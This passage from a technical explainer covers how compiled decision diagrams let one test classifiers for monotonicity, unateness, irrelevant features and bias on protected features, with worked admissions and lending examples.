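For the congressional classifier, N² is about 397,000, not much less than the 524,288 pairs of instances that brute force would compare. The advantage grows with the number of features. Shih's largest tcc4e diagram, with 38 features and 22,508 nodes, has about 507 million pairs of nodes, compared with 5.2 trillion pairs of instances that differ in one feature. Filling half a billion table entries also takes little time next to the 25 hours of compilation.

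The node test also identifies the features responsible for a failure. For every node that tests X, some assignment to the features before X in the order leads to that node, and its two branches represent f under that assignment with X set to 0 and to 1. The function is therefore monotone in X exactly when every node that tests X passes. If no node tests X, f does not depend on X and so is monotone in it.

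### Extracting a counterexample

A node that tests X fails the monotonicity check if its 0-branch does not entail its 1-branch. When this happens, we can read two instances from the diagram that show why the node fails.

1. Follow any path from the root to this node and record the values of the features on it.
2. Starting from the node's two branches, repeatedly choose a value of the next feature for which entailment still fails, and record it. This ends at sink 1 for the 0-branch and sink 0 for the 1-branch.
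3. Give any feature that has no recorded value the same arbitrary value in both instances.

The result is a pair of instances that differ only in X, with a positive decision when X is 0 and a negative one when X is 1. Finding the pair takes at most n steps once the table is complete. We can then confirm the violation by running the original classifier on both instances, even if we do not trust the compiler. If the test finds no violation, there is no similarly short check, and we have to rely on the diagram being correct.

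Consider the function

f = (A and B) or (Ā and C).

A lender might check salary (B) for employees (A = 1) and business profits (C) for the self-employed (A = 0). With the order A, B, C, the root's 0-edge leads to a node that tests C, and its 1-edge leads to a node that tests B. The nodes for B and C pass, since each goes to sink 0 on 0 and sink 1 on 1. At the root, f|ā = C and f|a = B, so the root passes only if C entails B. It fails because C can be 1 when B is 0. With B = 0 and C = 1, changing A from 0 to 1 changes the decision from positive to negative, so an applicant with business profits but no salary loses the loan if classed as an employee.

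### Unate functions

Sometimes a function fails the test only because we have labelled a feature's values the wrong way round. If a lender's classifier has a feature for missed payments, changing it from 0 to 1 should make approval less likely. A function is unate if each feature has a direction in which changing it never turns a positive decision negative, meaning that for every feature X, either f|x̄ entails f|x or f|x entails f|x̄. We can make a unate function monotone by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on each feature for which only the second entailment holds.

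To test a feature for unateness, we check entailment in both directions. The table of node pairs already contains both answers, so the bound stays quadratic. In their technical report *Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams as Knowledge-Bases* (1999), Horiyama and Ibaraki also state that unateness can be tested in polynomial time.

The lender's function is not unate in A, because B does not entail C either. With B = 1 and C = 0, changing A from 0 to 1 turns a negative decision into a positive one. The earlier pair changed in the opposite direction, so relabelling A cannot make the function monotone.

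Raising a feature must also move the decision in the same direction at every node that tests it. With the order B, C, A, the same function has two nodes that test A. At the node reached when B = 0 and C = 1, raising A makes the decision negative. At the node reached when B = 1 and C = 0, raising A makes it positive. Each node passes on its own, but the directions differ, so the function is not monotone in A.

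For some classifiers, we can establish unateness without a diagram. A naive Bayes classifier with binary features is always unate, because the larger of each feature's two fixed multipliers determines the feature's direction. In a linear classifier, the sign of each feature's weight determines its direction. Shih and colleagues report that the congressional classifier is not monotone, but it must be unate because it is naive Bayes. It fails to be monotone because a yes-vote on some issues points towards the Democrats. Tests on diagrams are more informative for classifiers in which features interact, such as general Bayesian networks and neural networks with hidden layers.

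### Features with several ordered values

Suppose a feature X has the values 0, 1, …, m in increasing order. The classifier f is monotone in X if raising X never turns a positive decision negative. We need to compare only neighbouring values because entailment is transitive. If f with X = 0 entails f with X = 1, and f with X = 1 entails f with X = 2, then f with X = 0 entails f with X = 2. This means m entailment tests are enough, although there are m(m + 1)/2 pairs of values. Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008), in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, use the same argument to compare fewer probabilities.

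In a decision diagram with multi-valued features, each node has one outgoing edge for each value of its feature. For the classifier to be monotone, at every node the branch for each value must entail the branch for the next value. With at most b values per feature, comparing two nodes takes up to b lookups, so the bound becomes O(bN²).

The order of a feature's values has to come from knowledge of the subject. For a network that diagnoses swine fever, van der Gaag and colleagues ordered each symptom's values from what a vet would find in a healthy pig to what most strongly indicates disease. Monotonicity is not defined for a feature whose values have no meaningful order, such as the region where an applicant lives.

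When binary features encode an ordered value, a monotonicity test should compare only combinations that can occur. Suppose a classifier represents income by two binary features, M for at least $30,000 and H for at least $60,000. No applicant can have M = 0 and H = 1, but the ordinary test of M includes that combination and may therefore report a false violation. The correct tests compare the three possible income bands in order. The function with M = 0 and H = 0 must entail the function with M = 1 and H = 0, which must in turn entail the function with M = 1 and H = 1. If the encoding instead has one binary feature per income band, moving up a band changes two features, so we have to condition on both together.

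### Monotone decisions and monotone probabilities

A monotone decision function does not guarantee monotone probabilities. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2004) defines a separate property for each. A network is isotone in distribution if higher observations never make higher output values less likely. It is isotone in mode if higher observations never lower the most likely output value. With a binary output, the first property means that Pr(c | x) never falls when feature values rise, and the second means that decisions are monotone at a threshold of 0.5, with ties counting as negative.

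For a binary output, if raising the observations never lowers the probability of the positive class, it also never changes the decision from positive to negative. The reverse is false. In the paper's example, raising the observations lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.4 to 0.1, but the decision does not change because the negative class is more likely both times.

A threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 would reveal the fall. The probability is monotone exactly when the decision function is monotone at every threshold T. If x ≤ x′ and Pr(c | x) ≤ Pr(c | x′), then x′ reaches every threshold that x reaches. Conversely, if x ≤ x′ but Pr(c | x) > Pr(c | x′), setting T = Pr(c | x) makes x positive and x′ negative.

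The admissions classifier has monotone probabilities because each feature's multiplier is larger for 1 than for 0. Suppose the university adds a feature L for applications that arrive in the last week, and L is 1 for 45% of applicants in the positive class and 50% in the negative class. The odds are multiplied by 0.9 if L is 1 and by 1.1 if L is 0, so applying late lowers every applicant's probability. At the threshold of 0.50, though, L never changes a decision, so the decision function is still monotone. The lowest odds among admitted applicants were 1.29, which stay above 1 when multiplied by 0.9, and the highest among rejected applicants were 0.415, which stay below 1 when multiplied by 1.1.

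If the university raises the threshold to 0.55, this is no longer true. An applicant with work experience, a first application, a passed exam and a poor GPA has a probability of 0.587 with an early application and 0.538 with a late one, so raising L now turns an admission into a rejection. Anyone who changes a classifier's threshold therefore has to compile and test it again, unless they know the decision function has not changed.

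Van der Gaag and colleagues consider monotonicity in distribution more useful when the network's probabilities enter further calculations, and monotonicity in mode more useful when the network returns only the most likely value. A bank that sets interest rates from a default probability needs monotonicity in distribution, and testing a diagram compiled at one threshold cannot establish it. Testing every threshold is rarely practical, since n binary features can produce up to 2ⁿ different probabilities. Deciding either property directly on a Bayesian network is also intractable in general.

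With more than two classes, monotone probabilities do not guarantee monotone decisions. Van der Gaag and colleagues give an example with three ordered classes whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The probability of being in at least the second class rises from 0.75 to 1, and the probability of being in the third rises from 0.40 to 0.45, but the most likely class falls from the third to the second.

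### Explaining the decisions of a monotone classifier

A classifier's individual decisions are easier to explain once we know that it is monotone. Alongside PI-explanations, Shih and colleagues use minimum-cardinality explanations, or MC-explanations. To find one for a positive decision, we leave the features with value 0 alone and change as many 1s to 0 as possible while keeping the decision positive. The remaining 1s form the explanation. For a negative decision, 0 and 1 swap roles. Given an OBDD, we can compute all the MC-explanations of a decision, in the form of another OBDD, in time linear in the size of the original. There is no such guarantee for PI-explanations.

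In a monotone classifier, the MC-explanations match the shortest PI-explanations. A PI-explanation of a positive decision contains only features with value 1, because changing a feature from 0 to 1 cannot make the decision negative, so features with value 0 do not need to be fixed. The decision also stays positive if we set every feature outside the explanation to 0. The shortest PI-explanation is therefore the smallest set of 1s that keeps the decision positive. Longer PI-explanations have no matching MC-explanation. Of the three PI-explanations for the applicant with all four features at 1, only the shortest, W and G, matches an MC-explanation.

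MC-explanations and PI-explanations can differ widely when a classifier is not monotone. Shih and colleagues examined a Republican whom the congressional classifier identified correctly. His MC-explanations contained three yes-votes, while his shortest PI-explanations contained nine votes, a mix of yes and no. The MC-explanations keep his no-votes fixed without listing them, although several count towards the Republican classification. Because this classifier is unate, swapping yes and no on the votes where a no counts towards that classification would make the two types of explanation match.

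*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds one PI-explanation for a monotone classifier's decision by running the classifier only twice per feature. The algorithm maintains a lowest and a highest instance, which both start as copies of the instance to be explained. It sets each feature in turn to its minimum in the lowest instance and its maximum in the highest. If both instances still receive the same decision, so does every instance between them, and the feature can stay free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both instances and adds the feature to the explanation.

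For the applicant with all four features at 1, the highest instance never changes, so only the lowest matters.

| Feature freed | Lowest instance (W, F, E, G) | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | leave W free |
| F | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | keep F |
| E | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | keep E |
| G | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | keep G |

The result is F, E and G. If the algorithm processes F and E first, it frees both and returns W and G, so the explanation it finds depends on the order. The method also works for numerical features because it needs only their minimum and maximum.

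Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, a heuristic explainer for black-box models. On a bankruptcy dataset, Anchor ran the classifier 1,217 times on average and their program ran it 24 times. On a diabetes dataset, the averages were 2,967 and 16. For 64.1% of the bankruptcy instances and 18.8% of the diabetes instances, Anchor's explanation was wrong for at least one possible input. Finding all explanations remains difficult even with monotonicity, because Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with n features has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 PI-explanations.

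Their algorithm needs no diagram, but it assumes that the classifier is monotone and cannot detect when it isn't. On the lender's function with A, B and C all equal to 1, it first frees A, because the lowest instance (0, 1, 1) is positive. It then frees B, because (0, 0, 1) is also positive, and keeps only C. The resulting explanation implies that C = 1 guarantees a positive decision, but the function is negative when A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

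## How is an irrelevant feature detected?

A classifier is monotone in a feature X when f|x̄ entails f|x. If f|x also entails f|x̄, the two are the same function and X is irrelevant. Shih says f essentially depends on X if the two differ.

A classifier can use a feature in its calculations even though the feature is irrelevant. Lang, Liberatore and Marquis (2011), in *Propositional Independence*, give the formula

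A and B̄ and (A or C),

which mentions C. Whenever the formula is true, A is 1, so the last bracket is true whatever C is. The formula is therefore equivalent to "A and B̄", and C is irrelevant. Lang and his co-authors define a formula as independent of a variable if some equivalent formula does not mention it, and they prove that this holds exactly when setting the variable to 0 and to 1 gives equivalent formulas.

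### Conditioning and comparing

To test whether X is irrelevant, we condition the OBDD on X = 0 and on X = 1, reduce both results, and compare them. For a fixed feature order, every function has exactly one reduced OBDD, so X is irrelevant if and only if the two diagrams are identical. Conditioning takes time linear in the size of the diagram. The comparison takes constant time if the software stores each distinct node only once, because equal functions then share a root node.

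The entrance exam in the admissions classifier is relevant, since f|e and f|ē are different functions. If a feature has more than two values, we condition on each value and check whether all the resulting functions are the same.

### Scanning for labels

On a reduced OBDD, we can skip the conditioning and just scan the diagram for nodes that test X. Shih points out that X is irrelevant exactly when there are none. One direction is immediate, because if no node tests X, the value of X cannot affect which sink an instance reaches.

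The other direction depends on the fact that different nodes of a reduced OBDD always compute different functions. Suppose instead that two different nodes, u and v, compute the same function. Let Y be the first feature in the order that either of them tests, and choose the pair so that Y comes as late as possible. There are two cases:

- If both nodes test Y, their 0-branches compute the same function, and so do their 1-branches. The branches test only features after Y, so by our choice of pair, both 0-branches are one node and both 1-branches are one node. Then u and v are duplicates, which a reduced diagram cannot contain.
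- If only u tests Y, the function at v does not depend on Y. Both branches of u must therefore compute this function, and by our choice of pair they are the same node. Then u is redundant, which a reduced diagram also excludes.

Now suppose that some node tests X. Its two edges lead to different nodes, which compute different functions, so some assignment to the later features produces different decisions on the two branches. We can find one in the same way as a counterexample to monotonicity, but choosing values that keep the branches at different nodes until they reach different sinks. This gives two instances that differ only in X and receive different decisions, so X is relevant.

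A single scan checks all the features in time linear in the number of nodes, whereas the bound for the monotonicity test is quadratic. The feature order can affect the number of nodes but not the result.

The shortcut can fail if the diagram is not reduced. If we set E to 0 in the admissions diagram without reducing the result, node 4 still tests F, although both of its edges now lead to sink 0. A scan would count F as relevant, but the function is "W and G". Removing nodes whose edges lead to the same place is not always enough. Suppose the root tests A and its edges lead to two separate copies of a node that tests B. A is irrelevant, but the root's edges lead to the same node only after we merge the copies. So in an unreduced diagram, a feature that labels no node is irrelevant, but a feature that labels a node may be irrelevant too.

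### The effect of the threshold

At the original threshold of 0.50, all four features of the admissions classifier are relevant. If the university raises the threshold to 0.70 without changing the probabilities, two previously admitted applicants are rejected, with probabilities of 0.6105 and 0.5642 in the table of Shih and colleagues. The four still admitted are exactly those with work experience and a good GPA, so the decision function becomes "W and G". Its reduced OBDD has two test nodes, and neither tests F or E.

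For each feature, eight pairs of applicants differ only in that feature. The table shows in how many of these pairs the feature changes the decision.

| Threshold | Decision function | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (W and G) or (F and E and (W or G)) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.70 | W and G | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.95 | W and G and (F or E) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.70, F and E are irrelevant to the decision, although they still affect the probability. For an applicant with a good GPA and no work experience, changing both from 0 to 1 raises the probability of admission from 0.0426 to 0.6105, which is still below the threshold. With both work experience and a good GPA, the probability is at least 0.9057 whatever F and E are. At a threshold of 0.95, F and E matter again, because applicants with work experience and a good GPA also need one of them. Any threshold above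 0.6105 and up to 0.9057 makes F and E irrelevant.

A feature with a nonzero weight can therefore still be irrelevant at the threshold in use. If we write the naive Bayes classifier as a linear function of the log-odds, F has a weight of about 2.23 and E a weight of about 1.33, whatever the threshold. A feature with zero weight, however, is irrelevant at every threshold.

Irrelevance also differs from statistical independence. If the class is independent of X given the other features, X never changes the probability and is irrelevant at every threshold. If X ever changes the probability, it changes a decision at some threshold. But a classifier normally has one threshold, and a feature can carry information about the class and still be irrelevant at that threshold, as F and E are.

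A feature can be independent of the class when the other features are ignored and still be relevant. Suppose the class is positive when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin on its own is independent of the class, since the probability of a positive class is one half whichever way it lands. But both coins are relevant to a classifier that uses them, because changing either one alone always changes the decision.

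### One branch, one decision, or the whole classifier

When a path in a decision diagram skips a feature, that feature cannot change the decision once the features on the path have their values. In the original diagram, for example, the path for W = 1 and G = 1 skips F and E. Which features a path skips depends on the order in which the diagram tests them. With the order W, F, E, G, the path for an applicant with all four features at 1 tests W, F and E before reaching sink 1, so it skips G instead.

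*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's role in a single decision using the decision's PI-explanations, without reference to a diagram. A feature is necessary for the decision if it appears in all of them, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. The table applies these definitions to four applicants at the threshold of 0.50.

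| Applicant (W, F, E, G) | Decision | PI-explanations | Necessary | Relevant but not necessary | Irrelevant to this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | none | W, F, E, G | none |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | {W, G} | W, G | none | F, E |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | {E, G} | E, G | none | W, F |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | {W, F}, {W, E} | W | F, E | G |

The first two applicants follow the same path in the original diagram, which skips F and E. These features are still relevant to the first decision, because passing the exam and applying for the first time could compensate for a missing W or G. The second applicant has neither advantage, so F and E appear in no PI-explanation of the second decision and are irrelevant to it. A feature can therefore be relevant to a decision even if one PI-explanation, such as {W, G}, omits it. No feature in the table is irrelevant to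 the classifier, although each is irrelevant to at least one decision.

### Irrelevance and PI-explanations

A feature is irrelevant to the classifier exactly when it appears in no PI-explanation of any instance.

We have already seen one direction: if flipping X changes a decision, every PI-explanation of that decision contains X.

Conversely, suppose that X belongs to a PI-explanation S of an instance **a**. Because S is minimal, S without X is not sufficient, so some instance **b** agrees with **a** on the rest of S but receives a different decision. Changing X in **b** to its value in **a** makes the two agree on all of S, so the new instance receives the same decision as **a**. Changing X alone has therefore changed the decision for **b**, so X is relevant.

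An applicant with all four features at 1 has the PI-explanation {W, F, E}. Changing F does not change this applicant's decision. But fixing only W and E also allows an applicant with W = 1, F = 0, E = 1 and G = 0, who has a probability of 0.1218 and is rejected. Changing this second applicant's F to 1 raises the probability to 0.5642, and the applicant is admitted.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, prove a slightly stronger result. They call a feature useful if it changes the decision on some instance, and show that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant to some decision, and exactly when it is necessary for some decision. A related result for formulas by Lang and colleagues implies that the PI-explanations of positive decisions are enough to determine whether a feature X is irrelevant, because any pair of instances that shows X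 to be relevant contains a positive instance, and X appears in all of that instance's PI-explanations. At the threshold of 0.70, the only PI-explanation of a positive decision is {W, G}, so F and E are irrelevant.

### Why one decision can be harder than all of them

Checking whether a feature is necessary for a decision is easy. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision, so for a binary feature we only need to run the classifier once more with that feature flipped. This works even for a neural network.

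Relevance to one decision is harder to determine because the feature may matter only in combination with other changes. Huang and colleagues prove that determining this relevance is NP-hard for monotone classifiers. We can find one PI-explanation of such a classifier's decision by running the classifier twice per feature, but it is hard to find one that contains a particular feature. They also prove NP-hardness for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble OBDDs but can test the features in a different order on each path.

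For decision trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an algorithm that is quadratic in the size of the tree, but they leave the complexity for OBDDs open. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that the problem is in NP for any classifier whose PI-explanations we can find one at a time in polynomial time. This includes OBDDs and SDDs, so a single call to a SAT solver can answer the question.

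We can scan a reduced OBDD to find out whether a feature appears in any PI-explanation of any decision, but no paper in this literature gives a polynomial-time method for answering this about one chosen decision. The question about the whole classifier is easier because we can choose the instance. If a feature is relevant to any decision, it is necessary for some decision, which means that changing that feature alone would change the decision.

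Capdevielle and Cifuentes also use necessity to measure how often a feature matters. A feature's score is the number of instances for which it is necessary, which is twice the number of pairs in which it changes the decision. At the threshold of 0.50, W and G each score 8 out of 16, and F and E each score 4. A score of zero means the feature is irrelevant. To compute the score, we count the instances on which f|x̄ and f|x are both true and those on which both are false, and subtract both counts from the total number of instances.

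On three datasets, with 20 decision trees for each, the resulting rankings shared an average of 2.7 to 3 of their top three features with those of SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features. The top feature was never the same for the Adult income dataset, where SHAP ranked family relationship first and the new score ranked capital gains first. Since the new score gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including those that no real person has, it does not measure how often a feature matters in practice.

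### Several features at once

If every feature in a set is irrelevant on its own, changing any number of them together cannot change the decision, because we can change them one at a time, as with monotonicity, and no step changes it. A classifier with n features therefore needs only n tests, even though there are 2ⁿ sets of features.

Individual decisions do not have this property. The applicant with all four features at 1 would still be admitted after losing any one of them, but would be rejected after losing both W and G. The step-by-step argument fails here because the first change produces a different applicant, for whom the second feature may be necessary.

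The argument also requires every intermediate instance to be allowed. If two features always had the same value, we could never change just one of them, so both would pass an irrelevance test restricted to allowed instances, even if together they determined the decision.

### Positive and negative classes

With two classes, a feature is irrelevant to the positive class exactly when it is irrelevant to the negative class, because the function for the negative class is the negation of f, and two functions are equal exactly when their negations are. Negation reverses the direction of monotonicity, however. If raising a feature never turns a positive decision negative, then lowering it never turns a negative decision positive.

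With more than two classes, a feature can be irrelevant to one class and relevant to others. Suppose a classifier rates loans as low, medium or high risk, and uses one feature only to separate medium from high. This feature never affects whether a loan is rated low-risk, so it is irrelevant to that class. A feature is irrelevant to the whole classifier only if it is irrelevant to every class. If each instance belongs to exactly one class, we can leave one class out of the test, because the functions for the other classes determine its function.

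### Dropping irrelevant features

Shih recommends the test for Bayesian networks with several class variables, where each class may depend on only some of the features. Dropping the other features gives a smaller classifier that makes the same decisions. One network in the thesis diagnoses printing problems from 16 features. Shih compiled it into seven classifiers, one for each possible cause, with diagrams ranging from 31 to 890 nodes. Shih does not report how many features each diagram tests, but scanning a diagram would show which observations a technician could skip when checking for that cause.

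In the compiled diagram, there is nothing to remove, because a reduced OBDD does not test irrelevant features. In the original network, we can leave the irrelevant features unobserved. If X is irrelevant and **v** assigns values to all the other features, the probability without X is a weighted average:

Pr(c | **v**) = Pr(X = 1 | **v**) × Pr(c | **v**, X = 1) + Pr(X = 0 | **v**) × Pr(c | **v**, X = 0).

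Because X is irrelevant, the two probabilities of c on the right are either both at least T or both below T. Their average is on the same side of the threshold, so the decision stays the same. The same argument works for several irrelevant features, since they are also irrelevant together.

For the admissions classifier at a threshold of 0.70, dropping F and E leaves a naive Bayes classifier with only W and G.

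| W | G | Probability without F and E | Range with F and E | Decision at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0002–0.0060 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1438 | 0.0426–0.6105 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1218 | 0.0354–0.5642 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9732 | 0.9057–0.9971 | 1 |

The university could make the same decisions without holding an entrance exam. But the probabilities change, so the smaller classifier cannot replace the full one if the university also uses them to rank applicants. At the old threshold of 0.50, the smaller classifier would reject the two applicants whom the full classifier admits because F and E are both 1. Retraining on W and G alone could also change decisions, because the guarantee applies only if the remaining probabilities stay as they are.

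## What do the results reveal about a model's behaviour?

In the clearest published result, Shih tested the compiled diagram of TryKinematics at a threshold of 0.5 and found it monotone. TryKinematics is the Andes classifier that predicts from 24 binary features whether a student has learned to solve kinematics problems. Educational assessment needs monotonicity because a student who gets everything right that a passing student did, and more, should also pass. A classifier learned from data can break this rule, and testing it on a few dozen students might never reveal the violation. Shih's result covers all of the roughly 201 million pairs of instances that differ in one feature.

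Knowing that the classifier is monotone also makes explanations of single decisions more informative. Shih examined a positive decision for a student with five of the 24 features at 1. The MC-explanation contains three of the five, which concern using kinematics to find acceleration, duration and displacement. Without monotonicity, the explanation means only that the decision would stay positive if the other two features changed to 0. Because the classifier is monotone, the three features guarantee a positive decision whatever the values of the other 21, which covers about 2.1 million instances. Shih also found that changing a single feature from 1 to 0 could reverse the decision, and monotonicity implies that this feature is one of the three.

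### Verdicts on other classifiers

Shi and colleagues tested every pixel of their convolutional network for distinguishing zeros from ones. Most of the 256 pixels are unate, meaning that turning one on can move the decision in only one direction. Some pixels can move it in either direction, depending on the rest of the image, so the network is not unate, which means no relabelling would make it monotone.

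Other pixels have no effect on the network's output. Many of them lie along the right and bottom borders, and the network's design explains why those are irrelevant. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time, and a 2 × 2 filter then moves across the resulting 7 × 7 grid, also in steps of two. Because the edges aren't padded, nothing in the last three rows or columns of the image reaches the output, so those 87 pixels are irrelevant whatever weights the network learns.

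The network's output also does not depend on a block of pixels nearer the middle. These pixels feed only one unit in the second layer, and the output neuron's compiled function does not depend on that unit. The connections exist but the learned weights make them ineffective, so someone who looked only at the network's structure would have counted these pixels as relevant.

Even a pixel that passes the test for unateness may influence the classification more than it should. For one image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found that three white pixels were enough to guarantee that the network would classify it as a 0. When they set the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0.

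Few classifiers have published results of this kind. Shih's thesis lists 23 compiled Bayesian network classifiers but reports a monotonicity result only for TryKinematics, although the test takes little computation once the diagram exists. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had applied verification to case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), and had presented the compiler in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (2019). We cannot infer from a few case studies how often trained classifiers violate monotonicity.

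The classifiers that failed the monotonicity test include the digit network and the congressional classifier, although swapping yes and no on some votes would make the congressional classifier monotone. Neither failure exposed a fault, because nobody needs a vote or a pixel to push the output in only one direction. The test matters more for tasks such as assessment and lending, where a failure would contradict a rule that people expect the classifier to follow.

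### Measuring the extent of a failure

A counterexample proves that a classifier is not monotone, but the violation could affect one applicant in a million or one in four. To measure its extent, we count the contexts in which it occurs. A context for a feature is an assignment of values to all the other features, so a classifier with n binary features has 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts for each feature.

In the lender's function, (A and B) or (Ā and C), A is 1 for employees and 0 for the self-employed, B represents salary, and C represents business profits. Feature A has four contexts.

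| B | C | Decision if A = 0 | Decision if A = 1 | Effect of raising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive to negative |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative to positive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

Monotonicity in A fails in one of four contexts, and changing A changes the decision in two of the four. The second fraction, which we call the feature's influence, is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It equals Capdevielle and Cifuentes' score divided by the total number of instances.

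We can compute both fractions from a decision diagram without listing the contexts. For violations, we build an OBDD for the function "f|x̄ and not f|x", which is true exactly in the contexts where raising X turns a positive decision negative. If the diagram of f has N nodes, this one has at most about N². We then work upwards from the sinks, giving sink 0 the value 0, sink 1 the value 1, and every test node the average of its two children's values. The value at the root is the fraction of contexts with a violation. For the lender, the function is "C and not B". If the diagram tests B first, the node for C has the value 1/2, and the root averages 1/2 and 0 to get 1/4. We compute the influence in the same way, using the function that is true when f|x̄ and f|x differ.

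If f is monotone in X, changing X from 0 to 1 can only change a decision from negative to positive, so the influence of X can be computed as the fraction of instances with X = 1 that are positive minus the fraction of instances with X = 0 that are positive. In the original admissions classifier, four of the eight instances with a passed exam are positive, compared with two of the eight with a failed exam, so the exam's influence is 2/8.

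If a feature pushes some decisions towards positive and others towards negative, this subtraction gives only the net effect. Half of the lender's decisions are positive whether A is 1 or 0, so the difference is 0, as it would be for an irrelevant feature. One of Shi and colleagues' pictures of their digit network can hide effects in the same way. It colours each pixel by the probability that the pixel is white, given that the network classifies the image as a 1 and that all images are equally likely. This probability is 1/2 both for a pixel the network ignores and for one that pushes the classification equally often in each direction. Their separate picture of unateness distinguishes the two.

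Counting can also show how isolated a failure is. Among the images that differ from an image of a 0 by at most six pixels, Shih's 256-input network classifies 20,413,779 as an 8, or about 0.005%. Among those that differ from an image of an 8 by at most six pixels, it classifies 181,664,350 as a 0, or about 0.05%. These counts measure robustness to changes in any pixels, but the same method can count violations of monotonicity.

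Like Capdevielle and Cifuentes' score, these fractions give every combination of features equal weight, and results on real inputs can be very different. Shi and colleagues calculated how many pixels must change, on average, before a network that classifies ones and twos changes its decision. For their more accurate network, the average was 11.77 over all possible images but only 4.47 over the test images. For the less accurate network, the averages were 3.62 and 2.61.

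If the features are independent and we know how common each value is, we can use a weighted average at each node instead of a plain one. Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants have B = 1 and 10% have C = 1. Monotonicity in A then fails for 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of applicants, while raising A helps 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The influence of A rises from 50% to 74%, although the function is the same. If the features are correlated, we need a model of how they occur together.

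### Protected features

Testing whether features are irrelevant can show whether a decision depends on gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and they call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. A feature may become protected only after the classifier is designed, so it can be worth repeating the check on a classifier already in use.

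They illustrate these definitions with a different admissions classifier. It uses the same four features as before (work experience W, first application F, passed exam E and good GPA G) and adds R, which is 1 if the applicant comes from a rich hometown. R is protected. The classifier computes

f = (E and F and (G or W)) or (E and F̄ and R) or (G and W and R).

It admits the three applicants in the table, all of whom passed the exam and have a good GPA and work experience.

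| Applicant | First application | Rich hometown | PI-explanations | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {E, F̄, R}, {G, W, R} | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {G, W, R} | no |
| April | yes | no | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} | no |

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its PI-explanations contains a protected feature. All four of Scott's PI-explanations contain R, the protected feature for hometown, and the classifier would reject him if he came from somewhere else. Only some of Robin's contain R, so the decision about her is unbiased, but the classifier is still biased. None of April's contain R, so inspecting a single decision can miss the classifier's bias.

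With an OBDD, we can test a decision for bias without listing any explanations. We fix the unprotected features at the applicant's values, and the decision is biased if both sinks can still be reached. Scott's decision is biased because the remaining function is R, which can reach either sink. For Robin and April, the remaining function is the constant 1, so their decisions are unbiased. Darwiche and Hirth instead use the decision's complete reason, the disjunction of all its PI-explanations. They show how to compute it as a circuit in linear time, even when there are exponentially many explanations.

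A classifier is unbiased exactly when every protected feature is irrelevant, so we can check for bias by scanning its reduced OBDD for nodes that test a protected feature. If there is only one protected feature, this follows from the definitions, because bias and relevance both mean that two instances differing only in that feature can receive different decisions. If there are several, changing a biased decision may require changing more than one of them, but features that are irrelevant individually are also irrelevant together.

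Checking features one at a time can miss bias in a single decision. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with a good GPA who also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has a good GPA, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. Changing only his gender or only his hometown would not affect his admission, but changing both would lead to a rejection, so the decision is biased. The classifier-level check finds both features relevant because it also considers applicants for whom only one of them is an advantage.

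In the classifier that admits Scott, R changes the decision in six of its 16 contexts, always in favour of the applicant from a rich hometown. In four of these, the applicant passed the exam but has applied before. In the other two, the applicant failed the exam but has a good GPA and work experience. The influence of R is therefore 6/16, and 12 of the 32 possible decisions are biased.

Darwiche and Hirth also point out that this classifier is not monotone because of F, whose influence is 4/16. A first application helps in three contexts and hurts in the fourth, where the applicant passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown but has neither a good GPA nor work experience.

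### Features that stand in for protected ones

A classifier can discriminate without using a protected feature. Suppose a university removes R but keeps a postcode feature Z, which is 1 for 90% of applicants from rich hometowns and 10% of the others. If it admits exactly the applicants with Z = 1, R is irrelevant, but the admission rates for the two groups are 90% and 10%.

Two groups can also have equal approval rates when a protected feature is relevant. Suppose A is a protected feature in the lender's function, which approves employees with B = 1 and self-employed applicants with C = 1. If the same proportion of each group meets its condition, the approval rates are equal. Whether the requirement is equal treatment of otherwise identical applicants or equal rates between groups, a classifier can meet it without meeting the other.

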